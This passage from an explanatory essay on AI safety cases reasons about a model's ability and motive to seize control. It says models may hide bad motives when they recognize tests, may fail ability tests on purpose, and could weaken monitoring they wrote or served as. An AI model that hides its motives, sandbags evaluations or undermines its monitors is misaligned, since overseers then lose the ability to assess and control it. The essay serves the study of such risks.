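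- **Propensities** include misalignment with human intent, resisting changes to the model's goals, "power-seeking" and colluding with other AI systems.
- **Affordances and other sources** include the tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it.

These are nearly the same three factors that Bengio and colleagues use to explain loss of control. Under the code, a developer can't dismiss the risk by saying its model is only a good worker, or treat a model as power-seeking just because it works well. But listing propensities as a separate source of risk doesn't give developers a reliable way to measure them.

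### Why inability is easier to test

Testers can test whether a model can break into a network by giving it one to attack. One success proves that it can. Failure is less conclusive, but if skilled testers give the model good tools, plenty of time and extra training, and it still fails, they have a fairly direct reason to believe it can't do the task.

Testers have to try hard to find out what a model can do. The Redwood Research essay reports that a model completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects when it ran inside purpose-built software that kept it organized. More basic software wasn't enough, so a tester who had used only that could have wrongly concluded that the model was incapable of such work.

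Showing that a model lacks a motive is harder, because the motive might appear only in circumstances that nobody has tested. If a model behaves well in all of $n$ independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate of bad behavior is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures in ten million jobs. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and no safe test can include a real opportunity to seize control.

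A model with a motive to seize control has a reason to hide it whenever it recognizes a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognize tests more often. A model could also fail ability tests on purpose, so the two kinds of test are not fully independent. A failed ability test is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying. Testers can partly get around this by training the model to succeed at the task, because it would then have to keep failing while the training rewarded success. No equally direct method exists for drawing out a hidden motive. Researchers can look for signs of one inside the network, but the tools for doing so are still unreliable.

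### When inability runs out

While a model is too weak to take over, a safety argument can survive a mistake about its motives. Suppose that a developer is 99% sure that its model couldn't take over and 90% sure that it has no motive to. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1%. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

Now suppose that the next model is clearly able to take over. The developer is still 90% sure that it lacks the motive, but the chance that it has both the ability and the motive has risen a hundredfold, to 10%. This happened even though the developer learned nothing bad about the model's goals. To get back to 0.1%, the developer would need to be 99.9% sure that the model lacks the motive, and behavioral tests alone could hardly justify that confidence.

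The other option is to make an attempt less likely to succeed. If monitoring and restricted access had a 95% chance of stopping an attempt, the risk would fall from 10% to 0.5%. This protection doesn't depend on knowing the model's motives, and developers can test it directly by having people or other models try to get past it. But if the developer has let the model write the monitoring software, or uses a copy of the model as the monitor, a bad motive could also weaken the protection against it.

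In some areas, it is already getting harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skills to do harm. Anthropic's 2025 argument relied partly on Claude Opus 4 being bad at complex sabotage, but by December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network without help. A developer whose model can hack this well has to rest more of its safety argument on monitoring and on what it believes about the model's motives.
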